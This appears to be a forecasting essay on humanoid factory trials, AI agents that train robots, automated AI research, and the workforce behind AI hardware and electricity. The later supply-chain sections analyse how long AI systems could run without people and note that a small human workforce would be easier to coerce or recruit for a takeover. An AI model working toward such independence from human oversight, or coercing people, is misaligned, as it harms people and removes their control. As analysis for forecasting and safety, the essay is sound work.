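Robots that can learn new tasks are rare even in factories, which are more predictable than kitchens. Over the past five years, China's factories installed more industrial robots than factories in all other countries combined, but MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, notes that most are fixed machines with a single purpose. Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people, make up a tiny share of production. A few companies have put them on working production lines and published some results.

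### What the robots do

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi tests humanoid robots in its own car factory. In March 2026 they spent three hours fitting self-tapping nuts to both sides of a car part. According to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026), they succeeded 90.2% of the time and kept to the line's pace of 76 seconds per cycle. Three hours at that pace allows about 142 cycles, of which roughly 14 would have failed. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* reports that Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, called the robots "interns" and said that keeping up with the line was their biggest challenge.

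By July the success rate had risen to 98%, compared with 99% for human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026), so the robots still failed about twice as often as people. They had also started two new jobs, sorting panels and folding parts bins, and succeeded at each 90% of the time.

In November, Xiaomi ran an endurance test in which two humanoids took large, flexible panels out of bins and placed them in racks in the order the cars would need them. They worked for 8 hours and 5 minutes and stopped twice to recharge. When one of them dropped a panel, a third robot, on wheels, picked it up. Xiaomi says the robots met the workstation's needs for the day. But as Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* points out, the company did not publish a success rate, the number of panels per hour or how often people stepped in. If the robots were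 no more accurate than in July, they would have failed on about one panel in ten.

At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* puts their success rate above 98%, but they take 35 to 40 seconds per load, while a skilled worker takes about 15. In a year they handled just over 60,000 parts, which a skilled worker could load in about 250 hours, or just over six 40-hour weeks. The robots ran for about 1,000 hours, an average of 67 hours each if that is the total for all 15.

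A fixed robot arm can do a similar job in 10 seconds. ZhaoFeng uses humanoids because smaller manufacturers often change what a line makes, and a fixed arm can't simply switch to the new part. The humanoids also needed a lot of preparation. At first they could not hold the parts steadily, and they made about 15,000 practice grasps while engineers adjusted the grip force and software.

The American start-up Figure AI has released more detail than most about its work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its Figure 02 robot placed three sheet-metal parts on a fixture, accurate to within 5 millimetres, and conventional robot arms then welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts. Writing for BMW, Torka confirms the figure of 30,000 cars in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI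 in production*.

Figure published targets of placing all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and needing no human intervention during a shift, but it did not say whether the robot met them. The required cycle was 84 seconds, yet 30,000 cars in 1,250 hours averages one every 150 seconds. Pauses in the production line or trouble with the robot might explain the difference. The forearm failed most often, and Figure redesigned its electronics for the next model, Figure 03. That model has begun sorting parts at the same plant, but Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* gives no speed, success rate or intervention rate.

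Tesla has much larger plans and has published less about how its robots perform. In October 2026 it started making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California, but did not disclose how many it had built. The first robots will go to an internal training programme, the "Optimus Academy", before they do any productive work in Tesla's factories, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

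Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that output of the Optimus robot would grow slowly at first. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that he expects work on the robot's reliability and service life to last until the end of 2027, and that the hands remain the hardest part of the design. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* adds that Tesla wants to keep the robot from wearing out after a short period of use, and that the robot's AI isn't yet ready for open-ended tasks. Musk has an incentive to make Optimus sound finished, so these admissions deserve more weight than his production targets.

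### What company reports leave out

Companies choose which factory results to publish, as they do with laboratory results, and they also choose which jobs to give their factory robots. All the jobs above involve loading, sorting, folding or fitting the same few kinds of part. The analyst of China's industries who wrote the City News Service article does not expect humanoids to take on wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production for at least another eight years.

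The companies also prepare the site. Xiaomi's factory already had more than 700 robots, and in the November test mobile robots delivered the bins of panels. Trials like these usually start at a controlled workstation with people nearby to handle anything unexpected, according to eWEEK's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock*. A robot's success rate at such a station is weak evidence of how well it would do even at the next one.

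It can also be hard to tell whether a person is controlling a robot remotely, in which case it still depends on human labour. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) reports that Tesla had people steer Optimus robots remotely at its "We, Robot" event without telling the audience beforehand. Xiaomi labelled its November video "Autonomous", but the public has only the company's word for that.

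Claims about how many robots are at work also need care. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a Figure robot had only practised outside production hours. After that, a single robot did the same limited job during production.

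Orders and agreements are even weaker evidence. A car-parts supplier agreed in August 2025 to buy nearly 100 wheeled, two-armed robots from the Shanghai company AgiBot, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025), which doesn't report how well the robots worked. The warehouse operator GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but this depends on trials that start in 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

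### How many people a thousand robots need

The most useful missing number is the intervention rate, or how often a person has to step in. Estimating it from the success rate requires strong assumptions.

A robot with a 40-second cycle and a 98% success rate, which is close to the figures for Kuavo, makes 90 attempts an hour and fails 1.8 times on average. If it never recovers by itself and a person needs five minutes to fix each failure, it needs nine minutes of human help for every hour it runs. A thousand such robots would need 150 people on duty.

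In general, *N* robots with cycle time *c*, success rate *s* and repair time *t* need *N*(1 − *s*)*t*/*c* people. The table applies this to a thousand robots. Its last column shows what would happen if all the people left and each robot stopped at its first failure.

| Success rate | Failures per robot per hour | People on duty | Time until half the robots have stopped, with no people |
|---|---|---|---|
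| 98% | 1.8 | 150 | 23 minutes |
| 99% | 0.9 | 75 | 46 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.09 | 7.5 | 7.7 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.009 | 0.75 | 3.2 days |

Raising the robots' success rate from 98% to 99.9% per part would greatly improve the economics. A thousand robots that take 40 seconds per part do the work of about 375 people who take 15. At 98%, the factory would need 150 people to help the robots, and at 99.9% it would need seven or eight. Even then, it would be far from self-sufficient, because half of its robots would stop within a single shift if nobody was there to help them.

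The assumption about recovery matters most. If robots corrected nine out of ten failures, alone or with help from other robots, the number of people needed in the 98% row would fall from 150 to 15. Xiaomi's wheeled robot showed that such recovery is possible by picking up the dropped panel, but one incident isn't enough to estimate a recovery rate.

The calculation makes other simplifications. It ignores the fact that a robot waiting for help has less time in which to fail again, which would lower the 150 to about 130. It also leaves out broken motors, worn-out hands and the time people spend walking between robots, which would raise the figure. Finally, it treats the five minutes as fixed, although picking up a dropped panel might take ten seconds and replacing a broken forearm could take hours.

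### The last few percent of a job

In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether companies will replace the remaining workers. Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, but thinks companies will keep hiring people for the rest as they expand. He points out that a simple robot bolted to the floor is usually cheaper, more durable and easier to repair than a humanoid. It might do 90% of a task if somebody puts a box of parts beside it, and it makes little sense to buy a walking robot just to carry the box.

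The reason for this is economic. If a task costs $100 in wages and a machine does 99% of it, only $1 of wages is left to save. A second machine that does the last 1% has to be very cheap to be worth buying, especially if that 1% consists of different odd jobs.

Lee therefore treats humanoids as an early warning of full automation. If robotics advances quickly but companies make few humanoids, he would take this as a sign that people will keep an essential role. If companies could put humanoids into more and more jobs, he could imagine automation reaching 100% after a decade or so.

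Cotra agrees that humanoids, or something more exotic, might be needed to automate the last tasks. But she expects specialised machines to remove much of the labour first, so she would rather track how many people the whole chain still needs. She also expects the remaining physical tasks to be automated at around the same time, as coding, conversation and essay writing were. Programmers had automated arithmetic and chess with methods specific to each, but those later skills all came from training on a very broad range of text.

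If she is right, the $1 argument is much weaker. The last 1% of one job may not be worth automating, but a single kind of robot that could do the last 1% of thousands of jobs would be very valuable. Growth would also increase the pressure to automate. A company that automated 99% of its work and then expanded a hundredfold would need as many people as it started with, and it might struggle to find them. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to put this pressure on chip factories.

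The trials give each of them some support. At BMW and ZhaoFeng, humanoids took over bringing parts to a fixed machine, the task that Lee gives to people. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, defends the human shape on grounds similar to Cotra's, saying that the same hardware can adapt to many jobs, according to The Insider's *Человекоподобные роботы Xiaomi впервые отработали восьмичасовую смену на автозаводе компании*.

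So far, however, every new job has taken a lot of work. Xiaomi spent four months raising its success rate on one task from 90.2% to 98%. At ZhaoFeng, oil stains, changing light and moving people caused problems that engineers could not fully reproduce elsewhere. The success rate there rose above 98% only after training on data from the production line. For now, Lee's description fits these factories better. Cotra's forecast would look much stronger if companies began to report that a robot could learn a new station in a day with little help from engineers.

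### A trial in a chip factory

Car factories are only loosely connected to AI production. A more relevant trial will begin in early 2027, when the chip maker GlobalFoundries starts testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot. Boston Dynamics (2026) calls this the first programme of its kind in semiconductor manufacturing. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* describes it as Atlas's first trial outside the car industry.

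The two companies will look for suitable uses for Atlas, work out what changes the factory would need, and begin training the robot on specific tasks. They have not disclosed the tasks or the number of robots, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le robot humanoïde Atlas de Boston Dynamics sera testé dans une usine* (2026), an AI-written summary. The same outlet reports that at a Hyundai training centre in Georgia, people still steer Atlas remotely as it moves and sorts car parts.

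GlobalFoundries already has more experience with Spot, a four-legged robot from the same company. Between April and mid-November, two Spots in Singapore walked nearly 900 kilometres and made more than 90,000 inspections beneath the main production floor. Boston Dynamics reports a 99% success rate for their missions, though it does not define a successful mission or say how often people helped. The inspections help GlobalFoundries find failing equipment before it stops production, but somebody else has to repair it.

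## Whether AI research can supply the missing robotics

In most of the trials so far, engineers and operators did the work of teaching robots new jobs. If AI systems could do that work, robots might improve much faster. Cotra's account of bootstrapping in Planned Obsolescence has three steps:

1. AI systems take over most of AI research. At parity, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.
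2. Their research produces systems that learn from far less data.
3. Those systems pick up robot control and industrial skills.

An Inference Magazine reader noted that people quickly learn to steer unfamiliar robots. An AI system far more intelligent than any person should learn at least as quickly, which suggests it could skip the second step, inventing better ways of training robots.

### Cheap tests and expensive ones

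The main objection is that robotics lacks the easy, automatic checks that mathematics and some programming have. An AI system can also test improvements to AI research mostly on a computer. Inference Magazine argues that we can't assume robotics will improve at the same rate, because somebody has to test a new robot-training method on a robot.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Improves the Robot?* why robot trials are a poor source of feedback. Sensors record only part of what happened, which makes failures hard to diagnose. The same movement can have different results, so testing each change takes many trials. Resetting the scene takes time, and a bad attempt can damage the robot or hurt somebody.

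Suppose robot trials take up a share *r* of a research project's time, and AI systems cut the time for everything else to zero. The project would then run 1/*r* times as fast, which is twice as fast if trials take half the time and a hundred times as fast if they take 1%.

Simulators can reduce *r*, but they only approximate friction and contact. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked three coding agents to make a robot push a T-shaped block into position. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed with a real robot. Xiao and colleagues point out that friction and the way objects move vary between trials and between robots.

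It can also be hard to tell whether a robot has succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of thirteen AI systems that judged the outcomes of robot tasks. The best scored 77% on a measure where guessing would score 50%. Lean's kernel, by contrast, almost never accepts a false proof.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that try to use their own experience to improve robots, and describes how a wrong judgment can badly mislead such an agent. In one simulated run, an agent wrote a program to check whether objects had ended up in the right place, using only 16 attempts as examples. Of the 699 later attempts that the program marked as successful, 91% had failed. The agent saved the program's verdict as a fact, and every later session relied on it. That run succeeded in 4.6% of its final tests, compared with 15.5% and 23.6%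 for two other runs with the same set-up.

New hardware takes longer still. Inference Magazine describes British research projects on touch-sensitive skins and artificial muscles. A capable AI system could suggest where to put the sensors, but a simulation wouldn't reliably show whether the material would survive a month of intense use. Physically testing a hundred samples at once would give better data, but it would still take about a month.

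### Eureka and its successors

Before language models could run whole experiments, they began to help train robots. To train a robot by trial and error, an engineer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, for example by giving more points as the gripper gets closer to a cup. Writing one is fiddly because the robot may learn to score points without doing the task.

In 2023, Eureka used a language model to write reward formulas, which score a robot's attempts at a task, and to revise them after seeing how well simulated robots learned. A successor, DrEureka, used a language model to help skills carry over from simulation to real robots. Another, Eurekaverse, had the model design the simulated surroundings where robots practised. The Eurekaverse paper reports that a full run cost about $15 in language-model fees but needed eight graphics chips for about 24 hours.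 Even in simulation, the robots' practice took far more computing than the language model's design work.

More recent agents can take on more of the project. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes one that ran a study of four-legged walking in simulation. Much of its work was engineering, such as dealing with simulator startup problems, rather than searching for better settings.

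### Project Fetch

In August 2025, Anthropic tested how far Claude's general abilities carry over to an unfamiliar robot. It randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team got a robot dog and had to connect to its sensors, write a program to steer it, and finally make it fetch a beach ball by itself.

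Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, where the other team struggled so much that the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously. A one-day trial with two teams is too small to measure Claude's effect precisely.

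In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working almost alone. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team that used Claude Opus 4.1 had taken 181 minutes, and the team without Claude had taken 361. Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks without people.

Ilie and colleagues attribute this improvement to general progress in language models, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to train its models for robotics. This supports the idea that progress elsewhere carries over to robots. But the improvement was largely in software tasks, such as connecting to a camera, and the robot could already walk. Opus 4.7 could position the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it controlled the ball too poorly to bring it back. A person with more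 robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the robot's hardware was capable of the task.

### Agents that run robot experiments

ENPIRE went further by letting agents develop robot skills through trials on physical robots. Xiao and colleagues gave the agents up to eight stations, each with a two-armed robot. The agents first used feedback from people to write software that reset the scene and scored each attempt. They then worked without human help, reading research papers, changing the training code, running trials and copying successful ideas from one another.

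The agents reached a 99% success rate on jobs such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie, but a run counted as a success if the robot managed the job within eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 40% of them would reach 99% this way. The robot could respond to its previous failure, so the attempts were not independent, but the 99% rate is still weak evidence of how often it succeeded first time.

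Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed to learn the block-pushing task from about five hours to two. The speedup was less than eightfold partly because the agents spent more time reading each other's work. Notes from the pin task helped agents learn to insert graphics chips into a motherboard, a task closer to data-centre maintenance than those in most robot experiments.

In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) tried to use as little robot time as possible. An agent running Claude Fable 5.1 built a rough simulation from a photograph of the robot's workspace, invented practice tasks and wrote reusable control programs. It then had five attempts at each task on a real robot, which took about ten minutes in total. After each attempt, it corrected the simulation where necessary and tested several possible fixes in it before using the robot again.

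The finished programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials, which involved putting plates in a box, folding a towel, and scanning and packing two objects. Control programs that a language model wrote in one go, with no practice, failed all 30. A method modelled on DrEureka, with practice only in simulation, succeeded twice. Hu and colleagues' version of ENPIRE succeeded three times, but it was limited to the same five attempts per task, far fewer than the original used.

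General knowledge of code and physics was therefore not enough for these jobs, but it let the agent learn a great deal from ten minutes with a robot. This weakens the objection about slow experiments, at least for short tabletop tasks. Mistakes in a mine or a power station would be much harder to simulate and more expensive.

Wang and colleagues tested how well such learning generalises, using seven language models, 330 simulated tasks and five real ones. Claude Opus 5's control programs succeeded 87.8% of the time from new starting positions on simulated tasks the model had practised. They succeeded 33.3% of the time on new tasks in the same simulator and 28.7% of the time in a different simulator, even though the model could explore the new scenes first.

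On the real robot, agents practised each task for up to 12 hours. Wang and colleagues then examined all 116 tests in which the resulting programs failed or only partly succeeded. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit or followed a rule that the agent had chosen, often after a single mishap in practice. For example, Fable 5.1 decided that an arm could reach only 49 centimetres, although tilting the gripper slightly would have let it reach 56. Better robot hands wouldn't fix this problem, but a more careful researcher would have tested the limit again. This supports Cotra's view that intelligence is the bigger bottleneck for many tasks.

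People still helped with each of these experiments.

| Study | Result on real robots | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Ilie and colleagues | Fast on software tasks; failed to fetch the ball | Connected a laptop, approved commands and the move to each new task |
| Xiao and colleagues | 99% success within eight retries | Provided examples of success and failure, and feedback on the resetting and scoring software |
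| Hu and colleagues | 26 successes in 30 trials | Reset the scene between practice attempts; supplied basic robot software and 3D models |
| Wang and colleagues | Average scores from 36% to 88%, depending on the model and method | Supplied tools for vision and movement, arranged the test scenes and confirmed the verdicts |

### Strong models and direct control

Models with greater general ability usually did better with robots. Wang and colleagues compared five models in simulation, and the models' ranking followed a general index of AI ability on four of the five groups of tasks. Hu and colleagues found that replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate on simulated barcode tasks from 67% to 82%.

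Strength in mathematics is a less reliable guide to robotics ability. Astra solved Erdős problems that Fable 5.1 could not, but in SEAR's tests on a real robot its programs scored 41.4%, compared with 70.2% for Fable's. Each model had only one practice run per task, so luck may explain part of the gap. Still, there is no sign that proving harder theorems automatically makes a model better at picking up objects.

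Astra did much better when it steered the robot directly, scoring 88% by looking at new camera images and choosing each command as it went. Fable scored slightly lower this way than with its finished programs. Astra's result supports the reader's shortcut, since the same model on the same robot improved greatly without a new training method. But the result comes from only five scenes per task, and a typical attempt took 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for a finished program.

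Hu and colleagues also tried direct control and found it impractical. The robot spent more than 50 times as long waiting for the model as it spent moving, and it completed none of the attempts within the time limit. Faster models might solve this problem. For now, direct control suits tasks where the objects stay still, so it doesn't suit steering a rolling ball.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

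Chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge as well as dexterity. In a conversation with Cotra, Lee suspects that this knowledge, rather than a shortage of workers for routine jobs, may be the main obstacle to moving chip production to America. He assumes that factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people partly because machines sometimes need fixing. If so, robots would still have to learn the work that manuals cover worst.

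Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that capable systems could rediscover it by experiment. Wang and colleagues provide a small test of the second claim. In 18 simulated tasks, they gave the robot a fault, such as worn gripper pads or a badly calibrated arm, without telling the agent what was wrong. With notes and code from earlier tasks, Opus 5 reached a success rate of 96% within half an hour, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 89%.

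This resembles learning that one particular machine needs unusual settings. But the agents could try again with almost nothing lost. In a chip factory, a wrong setting can ruin valuable material, and the damage may not appear until somebody tests the finished chips weeks later. The programs could also fail when conditions changed after practice. If somebody moved the main camera, programs that Opus 5 had written for the original position succeeded only 9% of the time, because they didn't check where the camera was.

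AI systems can copy what they learn, which gives them an advantage over retiring technicians. On the hardest group of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% without saved experience and 60.6% with code and notes from Opus 5. So once one AI system has learned to look after a machine, others may be able to take over the work quickly. Wrong lessons spread the same way, as the faulty checking program did.

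To teach an AI system most of the tacit knowledge in chip factories, somebody would first have to record what the workers do or let the system make expensive mistakes. Cotra's replies therefore apply better to a gradual transition than to a sudden one.

### How far AI has automated AI research

The first step in Cotra's argument is partly under way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

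Those hours measure activity rather than progress. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which research to pursue.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Neither company's figures show how much progress would continue without the researchers. Anthropic has also found that speeding up one part of the work exposes another bottleneck. By June, that bottleneck was people's ability to review Claude's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the date when agents might build their own successors only as "20XX?".

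Both companies evaluated their own systems. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude led, and OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents' tasks had succeeded. Both companies have an interest in making their products look useful, though OpenAI also published the intervention rate, which is less flattering.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports a more independent test. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

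Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models might do better. But the result fits OpenAI's own figures, in which agents do much of the work but very little of the high-level planning. It also fits the robot experiments, where agents achieved a lot by combining and adjusting existing methods.

### The missing second step

There is evidence for the first and third steps of Cotra's argument, but much less for the second. AI systems already do a large share of the engineering in AI research, although people still direct it. Agents have also taught robots some new skills within hours, but these were mostly for handling small objects on a table, so applying the results to mining and chipmaking is an extrapolation.

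None of these experiments shows AI research producing a system that learns from orders of magnitude less data. In the nearest test, Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 act as a researcher and train an existing robot foundation model on recordings of its own successful programs. On the hardest group of simulated tasks, the trained model succeeded 94% of the time when it had at least 300 successful demonstrations of a task, but only 20.8% with fewer than 50. Opus 5 ran into the same shortage of data that has held back human researchers. Nobody had asked it to invent a new learning method, so this doesn't show that it couldn't. But that would be open-ended research, which the agents in the NeurIPS test failed at.

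The improvements would also have to build on each other. Zhou and colleagues reserve the term "physical recursive self-improvement" for robot systems that use physical experience to improve both their skills and how they improve them, so that later gains are larger under the same conditions. They found no published system that had demonstrated this. Even saving useful experience can be difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol's own notes and code lowered its score on the hardest simulated tasks from 46.9% to 42.4%, although Opus 5's notes and code had raised it.

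The second step may not be necessary. If agents could keep learning one job at a time, with ten minutes of robot practice for each, they might eventually cover thousands of jobs without a breakthrough in how AI systems learn. They would need to reset and check their own experiments reliably, and the method would have to work for repairs as well as for plates and towels. A useful next test would give an agent an unfamiliar robot and a broken pump, with no scoring software supplied by people and nobody to reset the scene.

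## How many robots and people the AI supply chain needs

A robot that could repair an unfamiliar pump would take over one task from one technician. Nobody knows exactly how many such workers AI production depends on, but in her conversation with Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain, record what people and machines do at each step, and track how many "humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs".

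The closest thing to such a map is Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive atlas that divides the chain into 109 stages, from mines to chatbots. It marks 394 mines, factories and offices, and 32 "chokepoints" where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. But it tracks materials, companies and places rather than workers, so finding Cotra's number requires examining each step separately.

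### From the mine to the data centre

One of the first steps is mining quartz in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where it is unusually pure. Most of this quartz is made into pots in which factories melt silicon for chips, at more than 1,400°C. A machine dips a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pulls out a solid cylinder, which another machine slices into wafers. An impure pot would contaminate the silicon, and each pot can be used only once. The American Ceramic Society estimates that Spruce Pine provides 70% to 90% of the high-purity quartz for these pots.

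Mining and processing the quartz probably takes a few thousand people at most. Sibelco, one of the two companies that mine quartz at Spruce Pine, runs four processing plants there, but the whole group has a little over 5,000 staff across more than 30 countries. When the other company, The Quartz Corporation, closed one of its Spruce Pine plants, Kay reported in *The Quartz Corporation closes plant at Altapass* that it was cutting 20 to 30 jobs.

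They also depend on many people who don't work for them. In 2024 Hurricane Helene forced both companies to stop. Sibelco's site had only minor damage but still needed cleanup and repairs, and Engineering News' *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* reports that restoring power was crucial. Production restarted after a little over ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens*. Robots that could run the mine but not repair power lines would not have been able to restart it on their own.

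The wafers then go to chip factories, where machines build up each chip in layers. For each layer, they deposit a material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive film, print a pattern on the film with light, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. If Lee is right, machines already do most of the routine work, and people are there largely because the machines sometimes go wrong.

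ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the patterns on chips, and it is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. It has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. About 95% of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, but they need people to keep them running. ASML sends support engineers to its customers' factories. AI helps these engineers diagnose faults and plan maintenance, but the engineers still do the work themselves.

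ASML's sales give a rough idea of how much labour it takes to maintain and upgrade lithography machines. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, this work brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's €32.7 billion in total sales. If ASML's staff were split in the same proportion, about 11,000 people would work on machines that customers already own. The real number could easily be half or double that, and it excludes chipmakers' own technicians and everyone who services other companies' equipment.

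Finished chips go into servers in data centres, where technicians replace failed parts and maintain the cooling and backup power. But the largest group of workers is in the electricity supply.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million energy jobs worldwide in 2024. Its figure for jobs in generating, transmitting, distributing and storing electricity is 22.6 million, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*. More than half of all energy workers have hands-on technical jobs, such as electrician, pipefitter or power-line worker, compared with a quarter of workers across the economy. The IEA finds that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for these workers, because most of their tasks are manual.

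Energy companies have a strong reason to automate. The IEA surveyed about 700 firms, unions and educators, and more than half reported critical hiring bottlenecks. Two out of three new hires between now and 2035 will only replace people who retire. At least for electricity, this supports Cotra's view that companies will adopt capable robots quickly once they exist.

### Which workers count

| Step | Published headcount | What the figure covers |
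|---|---|---|
| Quartz | Over 5,000 | All of Sibelco, most of which has nothing to do with chips |
| Lithography machines | Over 44,000 | All of ASML, without its suppliers |
| Electricity | 22.6 million | The whole world's power supply, including people who build new capacity |
| All energy | 76 million | Electricity, fuel supply, vehicle manufacturing and energy efficiency |

Cotra's guess of tens of millions looks reasonable if we count the whole electricity workforce, and much too high if we count only AI's share. AI uses only a small part of the world's electricity. If that part were 1%, its proportional share of the electricity workforce would be 226,000 people. But if the other 99% of the workers disappeared, those left would be too few to run the same power stations and lines, and most of the system would fail.

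An AI population could get round this by moving to a few sites with their own power stations, which would need far fewer people. The size of the smallest group that could support AI after a careful reorganisation is more relevant to self-sufficiency than the number of people who support it now, and it can't be worked out from a headcount of today's companies. It also matters more for takeover, because a few thousand people are easier to coerce or recruit than ten million.

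Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them. Lee doubts this because he thinks the leftover human tasks are too scattered. Even if people only followed instructions from AI systems through earpieces, he guessed that it would take tens of millions of them.

As a rough check of this argument, if each of the 394 sites on Globaia's map needed 100 people, the total would be about 39,000. This is far below Lee's figure, even though it counts some sites that are only offices. However, the map mostly shows specialised links in the chain, while Lee's examples include ordinary work such as logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling through ducts to connect cables. His case depends on how much of this ordinary work an AI population would need. For example, it would have to keep the roads to its mines open, but it could do without residential roads.

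### How long the machines would run alone

If everyone vanished, the first thing most data centres lost would probably be grid power. Software can balance the grid's supply and demand from moment to moment, but nobody would deliver coal, clear fallen trees from the lines or repair a power station that had shut down to protect itself. One LessWrong sceptic's guess that AI systems would lose power within two weeks seems about right for most places, although a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could run for much longer.

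The chips would outlast the grid. If they fail at random and last six years on average, the middle of AI Impacts' range, half would still be working after about four years (6 × ln 2 ≈ 4.2). A training run on 10,000 chips would lose one roughly every five hours, so the software would have to handle frequent failures. Copies of a finished model would be less affected, because each needs only a few chips.

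The equipment around the chips might not last as long. If a building's cooling relied on ten parts without backups, and each part lasted five years on average, the first failure would come after about six months. Real data centres have backups, but nobody would replace them once they failed. A reasonable guess is that a data centre would run for days or weeks on the public grid, and for several months to a few years with its own power supply. These figures depend on assumed lifetimes, and no operator has a reason to test them.

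A few years would be a tight deadline for replacing the chips. According to heise online, even with experienced staff and a working supply chain, it takes over a year after a lithography machine is delivered for chips from the new production line to reach the shops. An AI population that started with too few robots would have to make more of them before it could build anything else.

### How fast people could make robots

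The world already makes tens of millions of robots a year, but few of them could do a technician's job. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, give these estimates:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
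| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the trend in humanoid production continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this figure much, because doubling production is much easier from a few hundred than from half a million. Most buyers also want today's humanoids for research or marketing rather than work, and they could lose interest long before anyone needed a million robots.

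The study therefore considers what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them became almost unlimited. Most parts would not be in short supply. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, sets of gears that sit between a motor and a joint. A small motor spins fast but with little force, and the reducer lowers the speed to produce enough force to lift an arm or a leg.

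A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads, and four cycloidal reducers, often for elbows. The annual limits are:

- Planetary: 3 million made ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 robots
- Cycloidal: 2 million made ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 robots

This is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but reaching it would require every reducer to go into a humanoid, and other machines need them too. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Warehouse robots can work without such hands, but robots that repair machinery may well need them.

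Manufacturers can expand the supply of reducers. Workers can make reducers without a clean room, and the parts need micrometre precision, whereas chips need nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand does jump.

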